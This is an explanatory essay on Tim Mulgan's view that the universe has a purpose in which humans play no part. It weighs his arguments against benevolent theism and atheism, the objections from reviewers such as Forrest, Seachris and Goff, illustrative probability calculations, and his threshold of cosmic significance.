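# Tim Mulgan's "Purpose in the Universe": a cosmic purpose that is not about humans

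## What is a cosmic purpose that does not include us?

Ananthropocentric purposivism (AP) is the view that the universe has a purpose and that human beings are irrelevant to it. "Ananthropocentric" means "not centred on humans". Tim Mulgan, a moral philosopher at the universities of St Andrews and Auckland, named the view and defended it at length in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015). According to his University of St Andrews staff page, *Prof Tim Mulgan*, his research centres on two questions, whether there is a God and what we owe to future people. He approaches the first question through ethics. In *Anselm on THAT, THIS, and panpsychism* (2025), he writes that his usual work is judging how good one state of affairs is compared with another. His earlier work on cosmic purpose assumes that such judgements make sense and works out what follows.

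In *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, a short essay based on the book, Mulgan describes Western philosophy as a marketplace that two package deals have dominated for two thousand years. The first is benevolent theism (BT), which holds that a loving God chose to create the universe, cares about the fate of each person, and permits evil because some greater good, such as human freedom, requires it. The second is atheism, which holds that there is no God and no cosmic purpose. On this view, the universe exists for no reason, evolution produced us for no purpose, and creatures suffer because the processes that made them are not directed at their welfare.

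Mulgan argues that the universe has a purpose, but that this purpose is not about humans. He agrees with theists that there is a reason why the universe exists, and with atheists that nobody arranged it for our benefit.

### What exactly the view denies

The book defines BT more tightly than the essay does. The philosopher Peter Forrest sets out its three clauses in his *Review of Purpose in the Universe* (2017):

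1. God loves each individual human being.
2. Human beings are an essential part of God's plan for the cosmos.
3. God created this cosmos partly because it would contain human beings.

Mulgan rejects all three. Forrest notes that this rules out the Incarnation, in which, according to Christian teaching, God became a human being.

Someone can reject all three clauses without believing in AP. An atheist rejects them too, and disagrees with Mulgan only about whether there is a purpose. A religious believer might reject the second and third clauses but keep the first, holding that God made the universe for reasons that had nothing to do with us and loves us now that we are here. So BT and AP are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. Mulgan acknowledges this, and by Forrest's account he concentrates on AP, BT and atheism because his main aim is to get philosophers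 to consider AP at all.

Forrest prefers to argue about the positions in between. He proposes replacing BT with the simpler claim that God loves each individual, human or not. He points out that Christianity implies neither the second clause of BT nor the third, and he concedes that Mulgan has a good case against both, but he refuses to give up the first. His complaint seems fair, and it makes AP harder to establish. A good many Christians could accept that the universe was not made with humans in mind, so Mulgan has to show more than that. Joshua Seachris, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, writes that the argument must show that whatever lies behind the cosmic purpose does not care for human beings, "either individually or collectively".

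### A purpose with or without a person

The phrase "whatever lies behind the cosmic purpose" is deliberately vague. Mulgan calls his view purposivism, not theism, because he wants to leave open whether the purpose belongs to anyone. He suggests that belief in a personal God may be another case of humans putting themselves at the centre, since we are persons and so picture the source of everything as a person. Seachris writes "G*" for whatever fills the role, personal or impersonal. Forrest says it is *as if* there were a God with a good purpose in which we do not feature.

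A purpose that nobody has seems less contradictory if "cosmic purpose" means a reason why the universe exists, whether or not anyone intended it. The most developed proposal of this kind is axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should, with no need for a creator to choose it.

Its best-known living defender is John Leslie, who taught for decades at the University of Guelph in Canada. In Kirk Lougheed's *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), Leslie recalls that he had the idea before he went to university and was later disgusted to find that Plato had thought of it first. His argument starts from the claim that some things have intrinsic value, meaning that it is better for them to exist than for there to be nothing at all. This is a reason for them to exist, even if there is no creator to act on it. Perhaps, then, the need for a good world is enough to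 produce one. Leslie distinguishes this kind of need from duty. It was good that a dinosaur enjoyed basking in the sun, though nobody was obliged to bring that pleasure about. On his view, an ethical need takes effect unless a stronger one overrules it. For instance, the need for humans to decide things freely may overrule the need for peace.

(Leslie himself uses "axiarchism" more broadly, for any theory on which value largely or entirely rules the world, so that belief in a benevolent creator counts as well. His own version he calls "extreme axiarchism" or "Platonic creation". Mulgan uses the plain word for the extreme version.)

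In his 1998 London Review of Books essay *Why anything?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit divided the view into three claims: it would be best if reality were a certain way, reality is that way, and the first fact explains the second. The third claim is the strange one. A creator who chooses a world considers the options, sees that one is good and acts. Axiarchists hold that the goodness of a world can explain its existence without anyone choosing it. Parfit thought they had some justification for this. If God can exist because it is good that God exists, then the universe can exist because it is good that it exists, and no creator is needed. A creator is also part of what exists, and so cannot explain why anything exists at all.

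Mohsen Moghri, in *The Best Possible World, But Not For Us* (2024), says that goodness "creates" the world only in a metaphorical sense. The explanation is not causal, and he compares it to the way a set is the set it is because of its members. The comparison is limited, since a set's members already exist, whereas the goodness of a merely possible world would have to explain why anything exists. Parfit conceded that this non-causal use of "because" is hard to explain, but added that nobody can say what causation is at the most fundamental level either. J. L. Mackie, an atheist whose verdict Leslie quotes, found "no actual contradiction" in the theory, but thought we should treat it as impossible because he did not believe in the kind of value it relies on.

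The sort of world we should expect depends on whether a person or a principle is responsible for it. A creator can pick one of several worlds that are each good enough. Because impersonal values cannot pick, Mulgan concludes that an axiarchist has to say that what exists is the best possible world, all the good worlds, or the best overall set of worlds. Suffering is therefore awkward for axiarchists as well as for theists. Parfit found axiarchism hard to believe because much suffering seems pointless, and if it is, our world is not part of the best possible universe. Mulgan is more sympathetic and says he leans towards Leslie's axiarchism as an account of ultimate reality, though he often writes in terms of God because readers find that easier to follow.

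One can hold both axiarchism and AP because they answer different questions. Axiarchism is a theory of how a purpose could explain the universe with nobody behind it, while AP concerns whether humans figure in the purpose. Leslie's version of axiarchism is fairly compatible with human values, but Moghri's is not. He suggests that the world has the best possible combination of order and diversity and that human beings are accidents, which is very nearly an axiarchic form of AP.

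### Indifferent, not cruel

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a God behind the purpose. Mulgan holds that this God is morally perfect but indifferent to us. This is an odd pairing, because we do not usually praise people for failing to care. Mulgan writes in the abstract of *Beyond theism and atheism* (2017) that "God cares about what matters, but we do not matter to God." Indifference is a fault when its object deserves concern. If nothing about human beings is important enough to count from the cosmic point of view, a God who disregards them has made no mistake. Mulgan's view therefore depends heavily on how much a human being is worth and whose standard we use to judge that.

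If a cruel God had made the universe to torment us, its purpose would centre on humans, as victims, and AP would be false. Such a God would also have inverted values, whereas Mulgan's God has correct ones. On AP, no one intends our suffering, which happens in a universe that exists for other reasons.

It is harder to explain why we should live any differently from atheists if God takes no notice of us. Mulgan calls this perhaps the deepest challenge to his view. He answers that a relationship can be one-sided. We could study the cosmic purpose, admire it, and perhaps even worship its author, without getting anything back. What we learned could also change our priorities. If we discovered that God made this universe because it contains complex phenomena united by simple mathematical laws, we would have a new reason to rank ordered, imaginative creativity above frivolous pleasures, one that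 an atheist with the same ranking could not have.

### Why the view needs objective value

All of this assumes that a cosmic purpose can give human beings reasons, which requires objective value, AP's heaviest assumption. Objective value is goodness or badness that does not depend on what anyone wants or believes. If cruelty is objectively bad, it would remain bad even in a society where everyone had learned to enjoy it. Without objective value, there would be no facts about value for a perfect God to know, and axiarchists could not explain the universe by its goodness. If human wants were the only source of value, a purpose that ignores them would be just another fact about the universe, like its age, and would give us no reasons. In her review, *Purpose in the Universe* (2017), Stephanie Rennick explains that Mulgan defends "Normative AP", on which the purpose grounds objective values and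 "external reasons", which apply to people whatever they desire.

Mulgan argues for objective value early in the book. Seachris describes him as arguing against non-cognitivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes rather than report facts; naturalists, who identify moral facts with ordinary natural facts; and nihilists, who think there are no moral facts. Mulgan also holds that objective values make no sense in a purely material universe, so they need God, or an impersonal equivalent, to ground them.

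Mulgan acknowledges that the argument is circular, since we need objective values to argue for the source of the universe, and the source then grounds those values. The circle is not vicious, because what we learn first need not be what comes first, just as we can infer a fire from the smoke it produces. But the argument can't persuade someone who doesn't already accept objective values, and Mulgan knows from teaching that many people don't. When he teaches Anselm, the eleventh-century monk and philosopher who argued that God must exist, his non-religious students find it hardest to imagine sharing Anselm's confidence in objective values. Even Leslie, who built his life's work on intrinsic value, allows that it might be "as fictitious as dragons".

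In the 2025 paper, Mulgan makes a bolder argument, adapted from Anselm. He claims that nobody can reason or deliberate without constantly judging some things better than others, and that such judgements presuppose an objective scale. A sceptic will ask why the scale must be objective, since people rank things by their own preferences all the time. Mulgan calls his claims bold and hopes to justify them elsewhere.

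### An ambiguous universe and a modest claim

Rennick quotes the book's first sentence, "Our universe is religiously ambiguous," which means that the evidence about God can reasonably be read in very different ways. Mulgan offers this as a charitable explanation for the embarrassing fact that two thousand years of argument have changed hardly anyone's mind. If he is right, any belief about God involves a leap of faith, and he recommends being especially suspicious of leaps that flatter us.

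Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University who also believes in a cosmic purpose, describes experiencing this ambiguity in Nigel Warburton's interview *The best books on Cosmic Purpose*. He taught the arguments against God and decided there was definitely no God, then taught the arguments for God and decided there definitely was. He eventually noticed that the two sets of arguments are compatible, because the first counts against an all-powerful and perfectly good God, while the second supports only a purpose of some kind. Goff says Mulgan also came to his view while teaching philosophy of religion.

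Seachris, who is a Christian, doubts that the evidence is so evenly balanced, and he thinks this doubt calls Mulgan's project into question from the outset. He adds that Mulgan cannot believe in the strongest kind of ambiguity either, since Mulgan thinks the evidence slightly favours AP. Seachris is right about this, but his first point is less damaging than it looks. Even if the evidence clearly favoured a God over atheism, one could still ask whether it favoured a *loving* God, which is the question Mulgan most wants to press.

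Mulgan's claim for AP is modest. The book's abstract describes the case for it as "at least as strong as the case for either theism or atheism", which could be true even if all three cases were weak. The University of St Andrews page includes a more ambitious second step, in which metaphysics either supports AP or leaves the choice open, and if it leaves the choice open, moral considerations tip the balance towards AP. The book also contains a dialogue in which converts explain how AP has changed their lives. Mulgan acknowledges in the essay that he invented these converts because he had not yet converted anyone.

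The thirteen chapters follow the borrowing strategy, as Seachris lays it out. After an introduction and the chapter on objective value, Part I (chapters 3 to 6) uses the theist's cosmological, teleological, mystical and ontological arguments against atheism. Part II (chapters 7 to 10) uses the atheist's arguments against benevolent theism, which concern the scale of the universe, evil, religious diversity and the difficulties of immortality. Part III contains the dialogue, a chapter on human well-being and a final one on moral theory.

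## Why think there is a purpose, and why think it is not about us?

Mulgan can borrow arguments from both theists and atheists because he thinks those arguments prove less than either side supposes. He maintains that, if they succeed, the theists' arguments show only that some God exists, and the atheists' arguments rule out only a benevolent one. In *Alternatives to Benevolent Theism*, he recommends the version of AP that includes a God to anyone who finds both atheism and BT credible. Atheists who think every argument for God fails have no reason to take this advice.

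### What the theist's arguments support

The moral argument starts from demanding duties, such as a duty to give up a good deal of money to relieve the suffering of strangers. If we have such duties regardless of what we want, they are hard to fit into a purely material universe. According to Forrest, Mulgan concludes that BT explains them better than atheism does, but that AP explains them just as well. The explanation needs a source of value, but that source doesn't have to love anyone. A defender of BT can answer that a loving God would also want us to know right from wrong, which explains how we know it. Mulgan replies that if BT were true, we should expect much less moral ignorance than we find.

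That seems a decent reply, but it leaves Mulgan to explain why creatures who are irrelevant to the purpose should have any access to its values. In his 2025 paper, he suggests that the universe may exist to be understood, in which case it is no coincidence that some of its inhabitants understand the values behind it.

The cosmological argument begins with the question of why there is anything at all. Science can explain how the actual world works, but not why there is a world. Theists answer that God made it, and axiarchists that it exists because it is good. Both answers give a reason for the universe, but we can't infer from them whether anyone cares about its inhabitants, since a universe with nobody in it would need explaining just as much. Atheists can say that the universe's existence is a brute fact. Mulgan thinks this is too easy when the fact is both unlikely and strikingly valuable,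 though it is hard to know how anyone could work out the odds of there being something rather than nothing.

The odds are clearer for the teleological argument, which in its modern form starts from fine-tuning. Several of the basic numbers in physics had to fall within very narrow ranges for life to be possible. One of them, the cosmological constant, measures the force that accelerates the universe's expansion. If it had been a bit larger, no two particles would ever have met, and if it had been below zero, the universe would have collapsed in a split second. In *Purposeful universe*, Goff puts the chance of getting all the finely tuned numbers right by luck at less than 1 in 10<sup>136</sup>.

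Improbability alone is not a reason to infer a purpose, because improbable things happen constantly. Nobody suspects cheating when a stranger wins the lottery, but people do when the winner is the partner of the man who runs it. Goff argues that a life-friendly universe is like the second case, because life has objective value and so was special before it existed. Mulgan agrees that fine-tuning arguments need very robust objective values. Someone who rejects such values can treat a life-friendly universe as one more improbable outcome.

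Atheists usually reply that there are many universes with different physical constants, so one of them was bound to suit life, and of course we find ourselves in that one. Goff used to believe this. He now thinks it is a fallacy, like walking into a casino, seeing one woman win again and again, and concluding that the casino must be full. A full casino makes it more likely that *someone* wins, but not that *she* does. Our evidence, he says, is that this universe suits life, and the existence of other universes doesn't explain that. Goff repeated the argument in Oxford University Press's *Beyond God and atheism*, and a reader, Alex Douglas, answered it in the comments with the example of the sprinter Usain Bolt asking why he is so fast. A geneticist can explain why some people are very fast, and there is no further fact about why the fast one is *him*. If Douglas is right, the existence of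 many universes would explain all there is to explain, and the best argument for a cosmic purpose would lose most of its force.

Even if the fine-tuning argument survives, it doesn't follow that the purpose concerns us. Mulgan distinguishes a direct explanation of fine-tuning, on which life is part of the purpose, from an indirect one, on which life is a precondition or by-product of something else. The universe could be tuned in a way that makes life likely without being tuned for life. And even if it was tuned for life, or for intelligent life, humans are only one kind of it.

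Mulgan takes mystics more seriously than many theists do. According to Forrest, he regards them as moral experts who are more in tune with the cosmic purpose than the rest of us. Unlike the psychologist William James, he doesn't think they all have the same experience underneath their different doctrines. This helps him with an obvious difficulty for his view, that many mystics report being loved. If a mystic's tradition shapes what she experiences, the love may come from the tradition. But the sense of a purpose might come from it too, and it isn't clear what entitles Mulgan to accept the purpose and discount the love. Forrest thinks mystical experiences do share a common core, the loss of any sense of oneself as an individual, and he takes this as evidence that the purpose involves more than relationships with individual creatures.

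Mulgan connects mysticism with the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the idea of God. In Forrest's paraphrase, mystics seem to be aware of something greater than anyone can conceive, and the best explanation is that they really are aware of it. In the 2025 paper's more traditional version, a being than which nothing greater is thinkable either exists necessarily or is impossible, so if it is possible, it exists. The weak point is the claim that such a being is possible, since one could equally claim that a necessarily existing island or evil god is possible. Mulgan tries to support the claim with his argument that reasoning presupposes an objective scale, adding that such a scale must have something at the top.

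The ontological argument is the hardest of the five borrowings to separate from BT. The first four arguments start from some feature of the world and conclude that it has a cause or reason, whose character can be left open. In the ontological argument, God's character follows from God's perfection, and Anselm thought a perfect being would be loving. To avoid that conclusion, Mulgan has to hold that a perfect being might lack concern for us and still be perfect, which the ontological argument does not establish.

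Some writers with no stake in AP agree that natural evidence has limits here. In *Cosmic Purpose and the Question of a Personal God*, Pinsent argues that we understand what a person is through relationships between an "I" and a "you", and that evidence about the cosmos can't give us such a relationship with God. He thinks that without revelation it is misleading even to call the source of a cosmic purpose a person.

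### What the atheist's arguments rule out

The argument from scale, as Forrest summarises it, is that in a universe this large and old, intelligent life has probably arisen often, and much of it is probably more advanced than we are. This makes it hard to believe that human beings are an essential part of the plan or the reason for it. The argument is no evidence against a purpose that never involved us. Forrest points out that it also doesn't count against God's love for each individual, because a God who can attend to everything can attend to each of us, however big the universe is.

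To argue that the purpose is not about us, Mulgan needs the argument from evil, and he emphasises the suffering of animals. Goff's example in the Oxford University Press piece is a North American shrew that paralyses its prey and eats it alive over several days. Theists such as Richard Swinburne answer that a world without danger would also lack courage, compassion and serious moral choice. Goff replies that even if this is true, a creator has no right to cause such suffering for the sake of those goods, just as a surgeon has no right to kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others. Mulgan wants more from theists than a proof that God and evil are compatible. He asks for a possible scenario that would explain why a God who loves individuals permits so much evil.

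AP can easily explain suffering, since it holds that the universe doesn't exist for our sake. Mulgan notes that amoral creator gods have never faced a problem of evil, because they have no reason to prevent suffering, and he wants the same advantage for a morally perfect God. But the argument from evil applies to any perfectly good being who could prevent suffering, whether or not that being loves us, if suffering is bad enough to matter. Mulgan therefore has to say that ours doesn't matter from the cosmic point of view. Goff told Warburton that he disagrees with the book here. He thinks all suffering is morally significant, including that of ants, if ants suffer, so he can't accept that a universe like ours is the work of perfect goodness.

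Replacing God with an impersonal principle doesn't remove the problem of evil. Nagasawa (2021) argues in *Personal Theism vs. A-personal Axiarchism* that if the world exists because it is good, as axiarchists hold, its evils need explaining just as much as they would if God had made it. He adds that axiarchists can't explain these evils as well as theists can, and that axiarchists who borrow theists' explanations end up with a view no different from theism. This seems right about versions of axiarchism that count human happiness among the things that make the world good.

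Moghri avoids Nagasawa's problem by changing what counts as good. If the relevant values are order and diversity, they compete. The simplest possible world would be empty, and the most diverse would have no order at all, so the best world lies somewhere in between and might well be ours. Moghri accepts the consequence that natural suffering is not intrinsically evil. Mulgan avoids the problem in the same way, so anyone who finds that consequence incredible will reject both views.

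The argument from religious diversity is that a loving God would want people to know about God, and so would be unlikely to leave them with so many incompatible religions. If the purpose of the universe has nothing to do with us, we have no reason to expect clear messages about it. This argument is in some tension with the argument from mysticism, because the more weight Mulgan puts on religious disagreement, the less he can put on what mystics report. He can say that mystics are experts on value rather than doctrine, but religious traditions disagree about value too.

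Mulgan concludes, by Forrest's account, that BT requires both humans and other animals to survive death. He finds little support for survival, except perhaps as part of a cycle of rebirth like the one Hindus and Buddhists believe in. So BT has a commitment that AP lacks. The Christian reviewer who doubted that the universe is religiously ambiguous replies that Mulgan has judged humanity before its story is over. Eastern and Western Christians have taught deification, the doctrine that human beings will share ever more fully in God's life, and creatures with that future might not look irrelevant.

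This addition isn't arbitrary, because we should expect a future life if there is a loving God. But the promise of a future life can't be evidence that such a God exists. It also can't defend BT if creatures like us can't survive death, and the reviewer concedes that the reply depends on the prospects for survival.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two sets of arguments work together. In this example, BT, atheism and AP each start with a probability of one third. The probability of a life-friendly universe is 0.5 on BT, 0.01 on atheism and 0.2 on AP. The probability of vast suffering, given a life-friendly universe, is 0.02 on BT and 0.5 on each of the others. Multiplying the two figures for each view gives 0.01 for BT, 0.005 for atheism and 0.1 for AP. Because the starting probabilities are equal, AP's probability given both pieces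 of evidence is 0.1 divided by the total of 0.115, or about 87%.

AP comes out ahead even though BT explains the life-friendly universe better, because BT does very badly on suffering and atheism does very badly on life. The result is sensitive to a few of the inputs, however:

| Assumption | BT | Atheism | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| An indifferent purpose makes a life-friendly universe no likelier than atheism does (AP 0.01) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
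| A perfect source of the universe would care about suffering (AP 0.02) | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| Many universes explain fine-tuning (atheism 0.5) | 3% | 69% | 28% |

The second row needs attention first, because if all we know about the purpose is that it is indifferent to us, we have no reason to expect life. A universe of hydrogen might serve the purpose equally well. Mulgan needs the purpose to have some content that makes life likely, and he supplies some. Forrest quotes him as saying that the cosmos is "governed by intelligible mathematical laws" and arranged so that creatures who can comprehend it will emerge. On this picture, minds matter to the purpose, and only human minds are excluded.

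Mulgan derives the content of this purpose partly from fine-tuning itself. He observes that the universe is orderly and friendly to intelligent life, and infers that understanding is a key cosmic value. If that were his only reason, he could not fairly claim that AP leads us to expect a life-friendly universe, since he would have fitted the purpose to the evidence. But he also argues that a purpose able to support human values had better be one that some creatures can understand. However, he allows in the same paper that a lifeless universe might be good enough to exist if it were orderly, intricate or beautiful. The more those values count, the less reason there is to expect life.

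The figure could be far below 0.2. With everything else as in the first row, the probability of AP stays above 50% as long as a life-friendly universe has a probability of more than 0.03 on AP, three times its probability on atheism. This requirement is modest, but Mulgan still has to give some independent reason to think it is met. In the third row, which reflects Goff's objection about suffering, a threefold improvement would not be enough.

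The equal starting probabilities are also open to dispute. A theist who thinks other evidence already favours BT, as the Christian reviewer does, won't start by giving each view a probability of one third. With the likelihoods in the first row, BT would have to start out ten times as probable as AP for the two to end up equally probable.

### Two rivals that the example leaves out

Two views besides these three fit this evidence at least as well as AP does. The first is Forrest's "generalised benevolent theism", the claim that God loves each individual. Forrest argues that to love someone as an individual is to love them with their history, and that nobody has a history before they exist. So God's love for us can't have been the motive for creating us. He suggests that God began with a good and beautiful plan like the one Mulgan describes, including laws of nature that cannot be broken, and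 came to care about individuals once they existed. God now helps them in whatever ways the laws still allow, and would rather mend what is broken than replace it, even if that means much suffering.

This is awkward for Mulgan, because Forrest can adopt any explanation Mulgan gives of suffering or religious confusion. Suppose we add Forrest's view to the example as a fourth option, with an equal starting probability and the same likelihoods as AP. Forrest's view and AP then each end up at about 47%. Mulgan can complain that God's love makes no visible difference to the world, but Forrest can reply that this is a reason not to rule it out. The evidence of suffering was supposed to justify the step from "not made for us" to "not loved", but it does so only if a loving God could have done more.

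The second rival view is Goff's. He proposes a purpose directed at life, so his view can explain fine-tuning, and it involves no all-powerful being, so suffering is little problem for it. He has changed his mind about the source of this purpose. In *Purposeful universe*, he considers laws of nature with goals built into them and a designer of limited ability, but prefers the idea that the universe is itself a conscious mind with its own aims. By 2024, in *A God of Limited Power*, he was defending a good God who could perhaps create intelligent life only by starting with something simple and letting it evolve, and who knew that the process would be horrible.

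Mulgan and Goff each give up one feature of the traditional God. Mulgan drops the concern for us, and Goff drops the unlimited power. In the example, Goff's God would score 0.5 for life and perhaps 0.5 for suffering, which multiplies to 0.25, higher than AP's 0.1. But the limits on this God's power look tailored to the evidence, since we have no independent reason to think that a being able to set the constants of physics couldn't make an animal directly. Mulgan's critics can object in much the same way to a perfect being who happens not to care about us, and Goff doesn't have to say that anyone's suffering is cosmically unimportant.

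### Does it count in a view's favour that it is unflattering?

If the evidence doesn't decide between several views, Mulgan relies on his warning against "self-aggrandizing leaps". In the essay, he applies it to atheism as well as to BT, because he thinks it is comforting to conclude either that we matter or that nothing does. AP is the most unsettling option, because on that view something matters and it isn't us. He thinks this should make us question our inclination towards the other two.

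This is a sensible warning about bias. If people believe in a loving God partly because they would like there to be one, then the number of believers is weaker evidence than it seems. But discounting bad evidence for one view doesn't provide good evidence for another. If my bathroom scale reads too low, I should stop trusting it, but I shouldn't conclude that I weigh as much as I can imagine. If being unflattering made a view more likely to be true, a God who despised us would be more likely than one who ignored us. It is also debatable which view flatters us least, since plenty of atheists would be comforted to learn that the universe had a purpose, even one that left them out.

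Mulgan leaves open whether humility brings us closer to the truth or only draws attention to options we have neglected. The second claim is easy to accept, but the first needs further support, and he offers an argument from probability. If there are very many kinds of creature and only a few are significant, a creature that knows nothing else about its position should expect not to be among the few. This argument relies on two premises, that there are many kinds of creature and that few of them are significant, and neither follows from humility.

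The warning also has little force against Forrest. Mulgan borrows the term "caprice" from the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham for the habit of giving ourselves a special place, and Forrest points out that it is irrelevant to a God who loves every individual. He says that God loves slugs too, in whatever way is appropriate to slugs, so believing in such a God is not very self-aggrandizing.

Mulgan's other tie-breaker is moral. The publisher's description of the book, reprinted by the blogger exapologist (2015), mentions the "crucial and underappreciated role" of evaluative premises in debates about whether God exists. It adds that AP and an austere consequentialist morality, one that judges conduct by its results, support each other. Using moral premises in this way need not be wishful thinking. If there are objective values and the source of the universe is perfectly good, then facts about what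 is good are evidence about what that source would do. Someone who thinks that suffering matters enormously will find it harder to believe that a loving God allows it for the sake of courage, or would rather mend a broken creature than prevent its agony. That person has moral grounds for rejecting Swinburne's God and perhaps Forrest's.

But the same moral view also makes AP harder to believe. Forrest describes Mulgan's ethics as a utilitarianism that gives great weight to suffering. If the cosmic purpose is the source of the values that give suffering this weight, it is strange that all human suffering should count for nothing in the purpose itself. Mulgan can use morality to break the tie only if he can explain how our pain can be objectively bad enough to make severe demands on us and still not matter to a perfect God.

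## What are humans and other minds worth if the purpose is not about us?

A utilitarian who accepts AP has to believe that a child's pain is bad enough that strangers should give up their money to stop it, and that a perfect God has no reason to stop it.

In chapter 12, Mulgan argues that human well-being matters, but not cosmically. Forrest traces this view to a "threshold principle" on page 275, according to which things below a certain level on an objective scale of value have no cosmic significance.

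In his 2025 paper on Anselm, Mulgan restates the idea by distinguishing valuable creatures from significant ones. A valuable creature resembles the source of all value in some way and to some degree, so its existence is better than nothing. A significant creature has enough value to count towards whether a world is worth creating. Because the cut-off for significance is above zero, a creature can be good in itself and still "not good enough to matter at all from the divine point of view". Mulgan says that perhaps we are such creatures.

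Mulgan has to deny that value below the threshold adds up, however much of it there is. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the threshold is 100, a flourishing human life is worth 5, and the life of some superior alien is worth 150. World A contains one such alien and a billion flourishing humans. World B contains the same alien and a billion wretched humans. If cosmic value added up, the humans in A would contribute 5 billion, and their happiness would be the main reason to create A.

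Letting human lives break ties between otherwise equally good worlds would be more natural, but then our suffering would need explaining again. A and B are tied in every significant respect, so a God who used human lives as a tie-breaker would choose A. On the strict version, human lives don't count even when counting them would make nothing else worse.

A softer option is that God gives us some weight but still leaves us to suffer, perhaps because removing our suffering would always spoil something significant, such as the simplicity of the laws of nature. But this is close to the theist's old defence that evil serves a greater good, and a loving God could have the same reason to allow suffering.

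### Would a perfect God apply a threshold?

If human suffering has no cosmic significance, it might seem to be no evidence that a world is worse. Mulgan can reply that world B is worse than world A but no less worth creating. He can answer Goff's objection about suffering in a similar way, by saying that our suffering matters morally but not cosmically. Neither reply explains why a perfect being who sees that one world is better than another, and who would lose nothing by choosing the better one, would still have no preference.

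The threshold measures how good a creature is, not how bad its suffering is, and a creature far down the scale might still suffer terribly. In a passage about matter, Mulgan reasons that nothing with negative value could come from a perfect source, and agony has negative value much more clearly than matter does. He could answer that God creates whole creatures and worlds, which are good on balance, and not the separate pains within them. But this answer requires human and animal lives to be good on balance, which someone who gives great weight to suffering may well doubt.

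Forrest asks why there should be a threshold at all. People need one because their resources are limited. Jains, whose religion forbids harming living things, object to killing slugs to protect a salad, but few of us share that scruple. God's attention has no such limits, and Forrest writes of the threshold, "I cannot understand why we would apply it to God."

But a cut-off can make sense even when attention is unlimited. A publisher with endless paper and time still has no reason to print a poem that is only slightly better than a blank page. This seems a fair reply about what God has reason to create, but it doesn't cover creatures who already exist. A couple may have had no duty to have a child for the child's own sake, but they owe the child a great deal once it is born. Mulgan's 2025 definition concerns which worlds are worth creating, so it supports the claim that God didn't make the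 universe for us but leaves open whether God cares about us now that we exist. Forrest's objection succeeds against a personal God.

The charge of neglect has less force against an impersonal purpose, which cannot give or withhold attention. If goodness itself explains the world, the threshold is a fact about which kinds of goodness can explain it. That fact would be mysterious, but no one would be to blame for it.

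### What would put a mind above the threshold?

The Christian reviewer who thought Mulgan had judged humanity too early also objects to one of his arguments, which is that we would have much better minds if we mattered to the purpose. The reviewer replies that for any finite mind, a better one is possible, so the same argument would make every creature irrelevant.

A fixed threshold stops the regress. A runner can qualify for a race by beating a set time, however many faster runners there might be. But then the possibility of better minds is no evidence that we fall below the threshold, and Mulgan needs another reason to think we do. The reviewer expects him to fall back on the argument from evil.

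Mulgan could also fall back on his argument from probability, that if few kinds of creature are significant, we are probably not among them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and 10 are significant. A creature that knew nothing about itself should put its chance of being significant at 1%. But we know we can ask what the universe is for. If only 50 kinds can do that, and those include all 10 significant ones, our chance rises to 20%. So the result depends on what makes a creature significant.

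Understanding is the nearest thing to a criterion in Mulgan's 2025 paper. This is awkward because humans have some understanding. They have worked out many of the laws of physics, and Mulgan's argument requires that they have reliable access to objective values. He admits that this is in tension with humility, since it is unclear how insignificant creatures could understand cosmic values or why those values should matter to them. His solution is to distinguish valuable creatures from significant ones.

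It works only if we occupy a rather narrow band, with enough understanding to discover the values and too little to count. This is possible. Plenty of people can tell a great symphony from a poor one without being able to write either. But nothing about understanding as such places the line above us instead of below us. Mulgan calls ours "comparatively feeble" and suggests that true understanding may have arisen in the distant past, may arise in the distant future, or may be all around us without our knowing it. (Goff described the book to Warburton more definitely, as saying that humans are an accidental by-product on the way to a greater form of life. The 2025 paper leaves the timing open.)

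### Many worlds and many kinds of creature

The paper starts from Anselm's description of God as that than which a greater cannot be thought. Mulgan shortens this to "THAT" and calls everything else "THIS". The labels are deliberately neutral, so THAT could be a personal God, a pantheon, a single undifferentiated One, or Leslie's whole collection of good worlds. THIS could be something THAT made, something that flows from it, or a part of it. Mulgan assumes that THAT exists, mostly speaks of it as a creator, and asks what sort of THIS we should expect.

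Mulgan uses two principles. The first is that the better a world is, the more likely it is to exist, because it resembles its source more closely. The second, cosmic humility, is that we should give special attention to accounts of the universe that don't flatter humans. In *Utilitarianism*, he explains that utilitarians insist on impartiality to guard against our tendency to give our own interests too much weight and to believe whatever lets us think well of ourselves. Cosmic humility applies the same suspicion to the whole species.

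Mulgan uses cats to illustrate God's options in creation. God could create no cats, only the best possible cat, every cat that is good enough, or the best set of cats, which might include some that wouldn't be worth creating alone. God has the same options with worlds. If God creates only the best world, we live in it. If God creates only the best creatures, we are the best, and if God creates only significant creatures, we are significant. Mulgan finds these stories suspiciously comforting. He prefers a creation with many worlds and every possible kind of creature, in which our world may be barely good enough and we are probably insignificant.

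He also argues from observation. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God made the single best world and filled it with life at every scale, on every planet, comet and star, but we don't seem to find that much life. If there are many worlds, every kind of creature can exist somewhere without existing here. This removes the conflict with observation, but it also means that hardly anything we could see in our own universe would count against the theory.

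The idea that God creates many worlds also helps with the problem of suffering, because God doesn't have to choose between worlds A and B if both are worth creating. But if B contains a billion wretched people, it is worth creating only if their misery is outweighed or doesn't count. So Mulgan still needs either the threshold or some compensating good.

### From humility to panpsychism

Panpsychism is the view that mind is a basic feature of matter, so that everything has at least rudimentary mental properties. Its rivals are materialism, which holds that matter is fundamentally mindless; dualism, which holds that humans have both a body and a non-physical soul; and idealism, which holds that only minds and their ideas exist. Atheists usually struggle to explain how mind arises from matter. Mulgan points out that believers in THAT have the opposite problem of explaining why a perfect spirit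 would produce matter at all.

His first argument is about value. On most accounts of THAT, inert matter resembles it least. A materialist world has many lifeless places, whereas a panpsychist world has some sentience everywhere. Dualist worlds also contain inert matter, and they combine two quite different substances, so they are unlike a simple and unified source. Idealism is harder to rule out, because idealist worlds resemble THAT most if it is pure mind. If THAT is beyond the distinction between mind and matter, panpsychist worlds arguably resemble it most. Mulgan allows that considerations of value may not settle the question.

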